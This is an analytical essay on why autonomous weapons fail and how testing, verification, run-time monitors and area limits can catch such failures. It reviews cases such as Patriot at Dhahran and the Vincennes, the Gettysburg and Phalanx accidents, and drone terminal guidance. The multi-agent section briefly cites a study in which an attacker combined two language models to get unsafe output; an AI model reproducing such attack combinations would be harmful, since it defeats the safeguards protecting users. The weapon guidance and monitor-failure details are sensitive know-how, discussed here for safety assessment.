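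The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency where Kuhn worked, calls this pattern the interaction rule. If it holds, testers do not have to try every combination of conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes tests of all combinations of four to six conditions as "effectively exhaustive", though it adds that they are not guaranteed to find every defect.

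If each of the munition's ten conditions has five values, covering every combination of values for any two conditions takes at least 25 flights. Covering any four takes at least 625, and any six at least 15,625. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that practical plans may need two to three times the minimum. A large programme could perhaps fly the 1,250 to 1,900 tests needed for combinations of four, but it would have to use simulation for combinations of six.

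*105min cst tutorial*, a set of slides from the Austrian centre SBA Research (2019), suggests that the rule may hold because programmers seldom write an instruction that depends on many variables at once. In 7,685 branching conditions from avionics software, the number of variables in a branch followed a similar pattern to the number of conditions in a fault. The slides also suggest that testing and use remove the simplest faults first, so a heavily repaired weapon might retain mostly complicated ones. However, Kuhn and colleagues found that failures in products already in use generally took fewer conditions to trigger than those in the NASA system under development.

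The evidence has gaps that matter for weapons. Only 109 of 342 recalls contained enough information to count the conditions behind the failure. Complicated faults may be more common among the other 233, because investigators can't count the conditions behind a failure they can't reproduce.

Testers must also choose the right values to test. Kuhn and colleagues note that the Ariane 5 rocket failed because of a single condition, a horizontal speed higher than that of Ariane 4. A test plan could cover every combination of its listed values and still miss this fault if none of the listed speeds were that high. Similarly, the F-22's tests evidently included no crossing of the International Date Line.

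They also discuss NASA's Remote Agent software, which is closer to an autonomous weapon than a medical device is because it planned a spacecraft's operations without human intervention. Tests of all pairs of inputs found over 80% of the faults that made it produce an incorrect plan or no plan, but only about half of the faults in its engine and interfaces.

The fault in the bus example depends on the order of events, which points to another limit. Kuhn and colleagues warn that their method may be less effective for software of this kind. NIST has since developed ways to measure how many sequences of events a set of tests includes, and it considers this measurement particularly important for autonomous systems.

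### Whether the rule holds for trained networks

If the interaction rule comes from how programmers write branches, there is little reason to expect it in a neural network. The network has no hand-written branches for recognising tanks, and its output may depend on thousands of pixels at once. To use combinatorial testing, engineers must describe each picture by a few conditions, such as light and distance, and divide each condition into ranges, but the network can still label two pictures differently when they fall in the same ranges.

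*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) tried the method on networks that read handwritten digits. The researchers found that the coverage of combinations correlated with the error rate on ordinary pictures, which critics had denied. The experiment did not answer the critics' other warning, that such coverage is weak against adversarial inputs, which are pictures altered to deceive the network. Pictures of single digits are also much simpler than battlefield scenes. The result supports using the method to find gaps in the data, but does not show that combinations of six conditions would expose nearly all of a network's errors.

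Testers can count how many lines of ordinary code their tests have run, but NIST notes that such measures do not apply to many AI components, so input coverage may be the only way to judge whether the tests are adequate. Testers could instead count how many of a network's artificial neurons their tests activate, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) cites studies in which higher neuron coverage did not necessarily reveal more faults.

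### Guarantees between modules

Designers can prevent some interactions by documenting what each module assumes and guarantees. Engineers then check that every assumption matches another module's guarantee. In the bus example, the fire-control rule assumes that a label and a track number refer to the same vehicle. The engineers would find that no module guarantees this. They could then make the tracker report every merger and the fire-control rule discard any label from an earlier picture.

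With this repair, the munition may never attack in a dense convoy, because outlines can merge so often that every label is out of date when it arrives. The repair also depends on someone having written the assumption down, so it does not cover assumptions that nobody noticed.

Recording the data that passes between modules helps engineers find the assumptions they missed. Practitioners interviewed for *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) said that without signals from earlier subsystems, they could not tell whether an alarm meant a critical failure or a harmless change.

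A trained module can be guaranteed to be right only with some probability, not every time. If each of five modules is right 99% of the time, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 5%, so the guarantee for the whole weapon is weaker than the guarantee for any single module.

### Formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a design has a stated property. Engineers describe the system as a set of states and the steps between them, then write the property precisely, for example that the munition never attacks a track that has merged since its last photograph. A program called a model checker explores every state the design can reach and either confirms the property or produces a sequence of steps that breaks it. For the original munition, it would produce the sequence with the bus, however unlikely.

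The number of states limits what a checker can verify. Fifty modules with five states each have 5⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10³⁴, combined states, so engineers have to simplify the design or verify it in pieces, and they risk leaving out the detail that causes the failure.

No one can write a precise property that separates all tanks from all buses in camera pictures. A proof can establish that the munition attacks only objects labelled "tank", but not that the labels are right. In a presentation to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Kuhn, Kacker and Raunak say that formal proofs work for some parts of autonomous systems but are limited. Proofs are most useful for the hand-written parts, such as the fire-control rule and the code that enforces boundaries.

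### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor is a simple, separately checked component that watches a complex one during use and overrides it when it exceeds set limits. For the munition, engineers would choose limits such as an area and a time, and give the monitor its own clock and navigation receiver. The monitor would check each reading against these limits and disarm the fuse if the munition exceeded them. Because the monitor is small, engineers can test or verify it much more thoroughly than the classifier.

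A monitor can enforce only the limits it can measure. One with only a clock and a map would allow the attack on the bus, because the attack took place in the permitted area at a permitted time. To stop it, the monitor would need to recognise buses, and would no longer be simple.

Adding a second classifier may help, but much depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each independently mislabels 5% of buses, both will mislabel the same 0.25%. If the second repeats half of the first's mistakes, both will mislabel the same 2.5%, ten times as many. Classifiers trained on the same pictures are likely to share many mistakes.

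An override can also create new interactions. A munition disarmed in flight still crashes somewhere, and a faulty monitor could disarm every munition in an attack. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* therefore recommends testing systems close to their safety limits and as they switch between normal and degraded operation.

### Limits on area and time

Commanders can restrict where and for how long a weapon operates even if they don't know how it might fail, which is the main advantage of such limits over monitors and proofs. If a unit launches four munitions and then waits to see what they hit, an unforeseen interaction can cause at most four wrongful attacks. If it launches 100 at once, all of them may be in the air before anyone notices the fault. Scharre thinks the risks of extremely simple autonomous weapons may be manageable if operators use them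 only in limited, controlled settings.

The boundary can fail if a fault cripples a munition's navigation, because the munition may not detect that it has left the area. Even if the munition stays where its commander intended, a road that was empty at dawn may be full of refugees by noon.

Keeping a system out of conditions such as smoke or glare is harder than keeping it out of an area of land. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) suggests warning users when a system reaches the edge of the conditions it was designed for, or adding a safety margin around those conditions. But the paper notes that the edge may be difficult to detect, and that checking whether designers have defined the conditions properly remains an open research problem.

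Strict limits also remove much of the reason for building some autonomous weapons. Munitions meant to search a wide area for hours without contact, for example, cannot do so if they are confined to one empty field for ten minutes.

### Groups of munitions and teams of AI agents

Using munitions in groups multiplies the possible interactions between modules. Ten munitions with 50 modules each have 500 modules in total, which form 124,750 pairs. Designers can reduce the number of interactions by letting the munitions exchange only a few types of message, but even one type can cause problems.

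Suppose one munition labels a bus as a tank with a score of 0.7, below its attack threshold of 0.9. It sends the label to two others, which pass it on as their own sightings. If a tank and a bus were equally likely to begin with, three independent sightings at 0.7 would justify a score of about 0.93. The group therefore attacks the bus, although only one munition saw it. Each munition combined the reports correctly except that it wrongly assumed they were independent.

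Similar problems arise in systems of several AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan, call other software and pass work to each other. In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, in which agents will scan intelligence and present options to commanders. Errors in a system that only advises commanders could affect what people order weapons to attack, although the system is not itself an autonomous weapon.

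*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and argues that tests of single agents poorly predict how a team will behave. Engineers normally fix the interface between two modules at design time and can test it, but the interface between agents may be text that one agent writes during the mission and another interprets. In one of the paper's scenarios, separate agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is valid on its own, but the plans make conflicting assumptions about where friendly forces are, and the error appears only when someone combines them.

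Two cited studies show that interactions between software modules can have large effects that are hard to detect. In one, an attacker obtained unsafe results 43% of the time by combining two language models that each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The attacker chose the combination, so this is not an estimate of how often ordinary teams fail. The other study found that for seven of ten recent methods of coordinating agents, the reported effect was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Testers could easily mistake such variation for an improvement.

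Richard and colleagues also say that nobody has validated the interaction rule for systems of this kind. They base their conclusions on the properties of agents and descriptions of test methods, not on trials in military operations.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) gives some direct evidence from a civilian case, an AI agent system in everyday use that had five incidents in one week. The system's developers found that every part was simple and correct on its own, and that every incident came from a combination of parts. Another time, an AI assistant's tendency to match symptoms to plausible repairs contributed to a chain of five "fixes" for a problem that only required copying one file. The developers studied only one system and do not claim that incidents are equally frequent elsewhere.

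Richard and colleagues propose several methods for teams of agents, including inserting known errors into messages to see how far the errors spread, and having separate agents check work before it moves on. Such checks can catch badly formed messages but may miss false ones that are well formed. Richard and colleagues also support reopening the approval of the whole team whenever an agent joins or leaves, rather than approving only the new agent. This could require a lot of testing. A team with five roles and three approved models for each role has 243 possible line-ups, and showing a failure rate below 1% for each line-up would take at least 72,657 trials in total.

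## The record of automated air defence weapons

Air defence weapons have combined sensors, software and human crews in combat for decades. Some of their worst accidents began with a software error, and others with a crew that misread correct data. Official inquiries usually explain how an accident happened and sometimes mention that someone had noticed the fault earlier. But armed forces do not publish how often these weapons have fired automatically, so the record is better evidence of why failures happen than of how often they do.

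### How much the weapon decides

Most of the known cases involve three American systems. Patriot is a land-based missile system. Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends a ship at close range. Crews can choose how much automation to use in all three. Scharre calls a weapon's operation semi-autonomous if a person must approve each engagement, and supervised autonomous if the weapon engages targets unless a person stops it. An accident with one of these weapons may therefore have followed a human decision to fire.

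Scharre argues that people control an automated weapon only if they can predict what it will do, including when it will fail, and can correct it in time. Supervisors need time to notice a problem and work out what to do, but an incoming missile may leave them less than a minute.

### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit defending the area, never fired at it. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, traced the failure to the battery's clock.

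When Patriot's radar detected an object that might be a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of detection to predict where it would appear next. The radar then processed signals only from a small area around that point, called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the computer confirmed it as a Scud and the battery could engage it. If the gate was in the wrong place, the system lost the missile.

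The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To make its prediction, the computer converted this count to seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth has endless digits in binary, as one third does in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it cut off the remaining digits, and each tick came out about a ten-millionth of a second short. After 100 hours, the clock had ticked 3.6 million times and the error had grown to a third of a second.

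| Hours of continuous running | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the range gate in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot officials told GAO that the system would not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours. Alpha Battery had been running for over 100 hours, so its gate had shifted about five times as far as that. GAO's distances imply a speed of 2,000 metres a second, somewhat faster than the 3,750 miles per hour it gives for a Scud. At the slower speed, the shift would still have been about 575 metres, more than four times the limit.

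A slow clock need not cause this problem, because the prediction depends on the time between two detections, and nearly all of the error should cancel when the computer subtracts one time from the other. The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 why the error did not cancel. Programmers had earlier added a more accurate time conversion to some parts of the software but not others, so the computer was subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one. If Skeel is right, the error became dangerous because the repair was incomplete.

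### A correction that arrived a day late

On 11 February, two weeks before the strike, the Army's Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20% after eight hours of operation. Engineers confirmed the problem, wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. It did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the strike, because the Army needed time to arrange wartime transport by air and road.

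Army documents that the Associated Press obtained describe the last stage slightly differently. According to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), the tape with the new software arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, but nobody installed it in Alpha Battery's computer until after the attack. Both accounts can be true, since the tape could have reached the country before it reached the battery.

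The crew could have avoided the failure without new software by switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. GAO reports that on 21 February the Project Office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long was too long. The Seattle Times, however, reports that technicians sent no alert. Even a crew that responded to the warning by restarting once a day would have run the system beyond the 20-hour limit for the last four hours of each day.

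Army officials did not calculate this limit at the time, although the calculation is simple. If the gate shifts by 20% in eight hours and the shift grows in proportion to time, it reaches 50% in 20 hours. The officials assumed that no crew would run a battery that long.

This assumption came from Patriot's original role. Its designers expected it to operate in Europe, moving every few hours and shooting at aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. After four hours, the gate for such an aircraft would have been off by about nine metres. In Saudi Arabia, the Army kept batteries in one place for days and used them against much faster targets, and these two changes made the fault dangerous.

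Testers could easily have found the fault by leaving a battery running for a day and then simulating a Scud. An eight-hour test that recorded only whether Patriot hit its target would probably have missed it, because the gate still contained the incoming missile after eight hours. The Israelis found the problem because they recorded the system's internal data. American commanders had external recorders but did not use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. After the war, the Army ran an endurance test to look for other faults that appear after long use.

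The case supports the test-and-repair argument in that engineers diagnosed and corrected the fault within days. During the conflict they modified Patriot's software six times, and each installation took a battery out of action for an hour or two. But 28 people died after the correction existed and before it reached the battery. The Army's investigators called the software fault the most likely explanation for Alpha Battery's failure to fire, but said nobody would ever know for certain. GAO checked the calculations independently and was more definite about the cause.

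### Two friendly aircraft in Iraq, 2003

Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed the missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

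A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence summarised in 2004, identified several contributing causes. Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because they covered many missiles from around the world rather than the ones Iraq might have. The Tornado did not answer the battery's identification signal, probably because its equipment had lost power. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poorer picture of the air traffic. The Army had also trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system.

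These causes include an overly broad target profile, an equipment failure on the aircraft, and a training problem. Removing any one of them might have saved the Tornado. The broad profile was the easiest to find beforehand, since testers could have run the flight paths of returning aircraft through the classification software and counted how many it labelled as missiles.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had falsely reported a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's later book, *Army of None* (2018), commanders had told crews after the Tornado's loss to keep their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could not fire until someone made them ready. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as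 soon as the launchers were ready.

The new procedure was a repair and may have prevented other accidents, but it did not change the classification software. It also depended on everyone understanding that an order to make the system "ready" would cause it to fire if it was in automatic mode. *Army of None* reports that the people who gave and carried out the order did not expect it to launch a missile.

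A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. It judged the system a substantial success against missiles. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. But the task force found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, that air defence systems shared too little information with each other, and that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The task force recommended giving operators more control.

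The task force noted that the identification problem had already appeared in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who studied Patriot crews for decades, wrote that operational tests had also exposed problems with misclassified tracks before the war. In these cases premise 1 of the test-and-repair argument was true, since tests revealed the problem. The argument failed at the next step, which assumes that people who know about a fault will repair it.

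Hawley also doubted that a human supervisor makes an automatic system safe. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that people are bad at watching a machine through long periods when nothing happens and then judging its output correctly within seconds. A crew that has seen Patriot classify thousands of objects correctly has some reason to believe the next classification. It needs independent information to disagree, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had very little.

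### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis system and was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter.

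The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's statements with the data Aegis had recorded. The data showed that the aircraft climbed throughout its flight and transmitted a civilian identification code, but several crew members had reported that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a military code. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress had led crew members to interpret what they saw as the attack they expected.

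The mistaken code probably came from how an operator used the equipment. He had to place a marker on the screen to choose the distance from which the system would accept replies. The investigators thought he had left the marker over the airport while the airliner flew on, so he could have received a reply from a military aircraft on the ground.

Some later analyses also suggest a cause for the mistaken report that the airliner was descending. Two ships had given the airliner different track numbers, and the network kept one and reassigned the other to a distant American aircraft. When the captain asked about the airliner by its old number, he may have received an answer about the American aircraft, which was descending. The imaginary munition's attack on the bus had a similar cause.

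The Navy would have needed to test a full crew under realistic pressure, with an airliner among the attackers, to find the fault, because tests of the radar and computers alone would have found nothing wrong. Fogarty's report also criticised the displays, which showed an aircraft's altitude on a small screen but left operators to compare successive readings to tell whether it was climbing. He recommended improving the altitude display, and the Navy later began a research programme on how crews make decisions under stress.

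The *Vincennes*'s downing of Flight 655 shows that human approval is not a reliable safeguard in itself. Supporters of automation sometimes cite it as a disaster that a computer would have avoided, but it is weaker evidence that an automatic system would have decided correctly across the range of situations a cruiser meets. A rule against firing at any climbing aircraft with a civilian code would have saved Flight 655, but an enemy who knew the rule could have approached the ship safely by climbing and transmitting such a code.

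### The Gettysburg, 2024

Another Aegis cruiser made a similar mistake 36 years later. On 22 December 2024, the USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first jet's two crew members ejected before a missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The Navy had been fighting the Houthis, an Iran-backed group in Yemen, and its investigation found that the cruiser's team believed the jets "to be enemy anti-ship cruise missiles" (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment*, 2025).

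The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's identification system had failed intermittently during the deployment, sometimes showing old replies or failing to match them to the right track. It also reports that Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share the positions of friendly forces, had been unreliable. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the engagements so that its helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was also having problems.

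*Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that observers on the USS *Gettysburg* thought every friendly aircraft had already landed, and that the two jets appeared as "unknown". The crew also believed that the identification system and Link 16 were working. *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (Defense-Aerospace) adds that reports of the failures had not made clear to decision-makers which equipment they could trust.

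This last problem may have been the most dangerous. A crew that knows its identification system has failed can ignore a missing reply, but one that thinks the system works will take it as evidence of an enemy. Suppose 2% of friendly jets fail to reply when the system is working and 60% when it is faulty. A missing reply makes it much less likely that the jet is friendly if the system is working, but should hardly change the crew's judgment if it is faulty.

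The captain decided to fire, so the engagement was not automatic. Investigators held him responsible and said that people at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy had removed him from his post in January 2025. Supervision also failed once the missiles were in the air. Both engagements took place within about a minute, and someone in the air radioed "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

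Official descriptions of the cause differ in emphasis. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy's own summary, lists too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group, and too little "forceful backup" (crew members challenging a doubtful decision) on the cruiser. It does not mention the equipment, so someone who read only the summary could conclude that a better crew would have fixed the problem without new software. But a naval officer told reporters that the identification fault affected ships "across the board", not only cruisers, and the Navy spent over $55 million on correcting Aegis deficiencies after the incident.

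Tests could have found much of this. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its strike group, and one official told investigators that he wanted a group exercise longer than two days, with time to find out what did not work and try something else. A useful exercise would have brought friendly jets back to the carrier while testers disabled the identification system or Link 16 without telling the crew. But the crews had already seen the faults repeatedly in the weeks before the accident and, as with Patriot in 2003, no one had repaired them.

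The investigation's conclusions about prevention are harder to assess because the Navy blacked out many of them. The Navy says it has corrected software and begun 15 training initiatives. No public figures show whether ships now misidentify friendly aircraft less often.

### Three American jets over Kuwait, 2026

A more recent case may not involve an automated weapon. CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had mistakenly shot down three F-15E fighters during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. The phrase "air defenses" suggests a missile battery, but unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* blamed at least one piloted Kuwaiti fighter. A Congressional Research Service study, described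 in Military Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026), also attributed the shootdowns to an F/A-18, though it relied on open sources.

The official cause remains unsettled. Financial Express' *US Iran war losses* reports that an update of 5 October still called the incident "apparent" friendly fire. Listing it as an automated weapon failure on the basis of the first announcement would probably be wrong. If a pilot did shoot down all three jets, the incident would instead be evidence of how often people misidentify aircraft.

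### Phalanx guns

Phalanx is closer to an autonomous weapon than the missile systems are, because it can complete an engagement on its own. Its known accidents are few and mostly minor by the standards of war. During a 1989 exercise, the Phalanx on the USS *El Paso* hit a target drone, then fired at it again as it fell. Some rounds hit another American ship, the *Iwo Jima*, and killed an officer.

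On 25 February 1991, the frigate *Jarrett* had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode near the battleship *Missouri*. The *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar-guided missiles. According to a later Pentagon account, the gun fired at the chaff, and a few rounds hit the battleship without injuring anyone. In 1996, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members survived, and investigators found that an officer had given the firing order too early.

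In each case the gun fired at something that looked like a threat on radar, roughly as its designers intended. The danger came from what lay near or behind the target. Designers and crews can prevent some of these accidents by blocking the gun from firing toward friendly ships. They could have tested the *Jarrett* case cheaply by releasing chaff near an unloaded gun and recording whether it tried to fire. Two of the three accidents happened during exercises, which revealed the hazards before a battle but injured or endangered people.

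Keeping the gun switched off is also dangerous. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was on standby and did not fire. In January 2024, the destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile. At that range a person has only seconds to act, and taking longer to make a more careful decision could lose the ship.

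### The South African gun

On 12 October 2007, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun went out of control during a live-fire exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. The accident became well known as a robot failure before anyone had investigated it. An army spokesman described the gun as computerised, and *Wired* ran the story under the headline "Robot Cannon Kills 9, Wounds 14". Lin and colleagues cited the report in 2008 as describing an accident with a semi-autonomous robotic cannon.

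In January 2008, South Africa's defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, announced that the inquiry had instead blamed a hidden mechanical failure that the gun's crew could not have noticed. Press accounts traced the failure to a sheared pin in the mechanism that turns the gun. If this explanation is right, no software selected the soldiers as targets, and the accident is evidence about the strength of a metal part and the layout of a firing range.

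Engineers can find weak pins by testing them under extra load, and then replace them in every gun. Solid stops that limit how far the barrels can turn would also protect people beside a gun, whether a broken pin or a software fault made it swing. The case is relevant to autonomous weapons because they also have moving parts, but it does not support the claim that armed robots are likely to choose the wrong targets.

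### How Aegis crews limit automation

Scharre regards the Aegis ships as the best example of safe practice with automated weapons, and he describes their routine in *Army of None*. Before a deployment, a ship's officers write rules, called doctrine statements, for how the system should respond to a certain type of contact in a certain area. They test the rules against simulated threats and revise them before using them at sea. A rule can require a person to approve each shot or let the ship fire automatically. The crew can activate a rule when a threat arises and turn it off afterwards. A separate switch can prevent any missile from launching.

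This practice addresses several of the problems Patriot crews had in 2003. Officers help write the rules they may have to rely on, so they have a better chance of predicting the effects. They can also make the rules narrower than the manufacturer's general settings. For example, a rule that covers only fast, low objects approaching from a hostile coast will exclude most airliners. The routine resembles that of the high-reliability organisations.

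Scharre's examples depend on highly trained crews who spend years with one system, and a less wealthy navy might buy the equipment without being able to copy the training. Even the US Navy does not always train its crews this well. Six years after Scharre wrote, the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired on its own side's jets. It had rarely trained with the carrier it was protecting during that deployment. Crews that follow procedures closely at a training centre can become less careful when ships are short of time, and the investigation found that important members of the cruiser's crew had not followed them.

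### What few known accidents can show

Defenders of these weapons have a serious argument in the record of Phalanx, which dozens of ships have carried since about 1980 with only a handful of publicly recorded accidents. The weapons engage a narrow class of targets, usually small objects approaching a ship at high speed. Crews train with them repeatedly and fire them in live exercises, and the open sea contains far fewer protected objects than a town. Hall also emphasises how long the United States has used lethal force automatically in defence, but he concludes more cautiously from the record of these systems that safeguards are needed against civilian casualties and attacks on friendly forces.

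Calculating a failure rate from this record requires the number of automatic engagements. If Phalanx has made four wrongful attacks, its failure rate is 1% over 400 engagements but 0.01% over 40,000. Nobody outside the armed forces can tell which rate is closer, and practice shots at drones may make up most of the engagements.

Years of service are a poor substitute for time spent in automatic mode. Suppose a gun has been on a ship for 40 years without a wrongful attack, but the crew put it in automatic mode for only 1% of that time. Only 146 days of its record are then relevant. If wrongful attacks occur at random, 40 years without one would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that they happen no more than once in about 13 years, but 146 days support only a claim of no more than once in about 49 days.

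Even when the figures are public, a weapon's error rate depends heavily on what the errors are divided by. The Defense Science Board reported about 41,000 aircraft sorties in the 2003 war. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,500 sorties, which sounds reassuring to a pilot planning a single flight. But it engaged only nine enemy missiles, so two of its 11 known engagements, or 18%, were against its own side. This second rate is more relevant to a battery commander who sees the system preparing to fire.

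The two figures differ so much because friendly aircraft greatly outnumbered enemy missiles. The task force estimated that Patriot batteries had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft, and that even a very unlikely error could therefore be expected.

Air Force Times reports that the Houthis had tried to attack the Navy in the Red Sea more than 200 times before the *Gettysburg* accident. Dividing the two jets by 200 does not give the failure rate of Aegis, because people approved many of the shots, some attacks required several missiles and others none, and the chance of hitting a friendly jet depends on how many were flying nearby.

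The number of successes is also uncertain. The Army at first credited Patriot with destroying nearly every Scud that Iraq fired in 1991. In 1992, GAO found that the strongest evidence supported a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of the engagements. The Army had not collected enough data to know how many of the other 91% succeeded. Public estimates of how often automatic weapons choose correctly need even more caution, because the Army could not count successful interceptions of large missiles over its own positions.

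The public record of accidents supports some conclusions even though it is incomplete. Each confirmed accident shows that a kind of failure is possible, and several similar accidents suggest where to look for more. For example, friendly aircraft were flying in a crowded sky in the Patriot cases of 2003 and again in the Red Sea. The number of publicly known accidents is also a minimum for the total. But these accidents are too few, and their circumstances too different, to fit a reliability growth curve and show that the weapons are improving.

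Governments could make better estimates of reliability possible without revealing how to defeat a weapon. They could publish, perhaps several years late, how many hours each type spent in automatic mode, how many times it fired in combat and in exercises, and how often its crew stopped it from attacking something friendly. The last figure would be especially useful. If a gun made no wrongful attacks in 1,000 engagements but its crew had to stop it 20 times, a version without a crew might have made 20 wrongful attacks.

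## The record of drones, robotic boats and armed ground robots

Armed drones, robotic boats and ground robots have a shorter record than air defence weapons, and people still choose nearly all of their targets. Most of the evidence about repairing them during a war comes from Ukraine, whose forces use thousands of drones a day. American forces have tested similar machines mainly in exercises, and soldiers and reporters have described many of the failures.

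### SWORDS in Iraq

In 2007, the US Army sent a few SWORDS robots, small tracked vehicles with machine guns, to Iraq. According to Lin and colleagues, a SWORDS robot could drive itself towards a location by satellite navigation, but a soldier fired its gun from a safe distance. In April 2008, news articles claimed that the Army had grounded several of the robots after they pointed their guns at friendly soldiers without a command. Later articles rejected that account but acknowledged malfunctions during development and testing, before the robots went to Iraq.

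Popular Mechanics reported at the time that the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, had traced one unintended movement to a loose wire and another to a broken solder joint. The company said it had duplicated the wiring and doubled the soldering. If so, its engineers found two hardware faults before the robots hurt anyone, and fixed them with simple repairs. The case has little bearing on target selection, because no software chose what SWORDS fired at. Lin and colleagues thought in December 2008 that the full story had not yet come out.

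### How terminal guidance works

Most drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot wearing goggles steers using video from an onboard camera. The pilot often loses the video in the last seconds of an attack, when the drone drops behind a rise in the ground or comes close to a radio jammer. Terminal guidance is a drone's ability to continue towards a previously selected target after it loses its link with the pilot, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study by former US Army aviation officer Steckler (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

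In a typical design, the pilot places a marker on a vehicle in the picture and the software stores the pixels inside the marker. In each new frame, the software searches near the last position for the best match. It measures how far the match is from the centre of the picture and turns the drone to reduce that distance. If the picture is 640 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees, a match 64 pixels right of centre means the vehicle is about 11 degrees to the right.

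A drone that flies at 20 metres a second and loses its link 300 metres from the target has to steer itself for 15 seconds. A lorry moving at 10 metres a second covers 150 metres in that time, so a drone that held its course would miss.

The same camera shows a six-metre lorry as about 4 pixels long at 500 metres, 19 at 100 metres and 96 at 20 metres, so the software must keep replacing its stored picture as the lorry's image grows. If a new picture includes smoke or part of a wall, the marker can slide off the lorry.

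Pilots who mark a target early may have only a few pixels to judge it by, but if they wait for a clearer picture, jamming may cut the link before they mark it. Steckler reports that some units have also reduced the resolution of the transmitted pictures to avoid detection.

A drone of this kind, like the early Switchblade 600, is not an autonomous weapon. Some Ukrainian companies also supply automatic target recognition, which identifies and classifies objects for the pilot. Steckler points out that American weapons have used both ideas for decades. The main change is the lower price. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for $300 per drone.

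*Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, ranks autonomy as the area where Ukraine's military AI has advanced most. Autonomy here includes navigation without GPS and the coordination of swarms. But in January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law called the state of swarm technology "overstated". According to Steckler, every unmanned system in the war still needs at least one human pilot.

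### Hit rates with and without guidance

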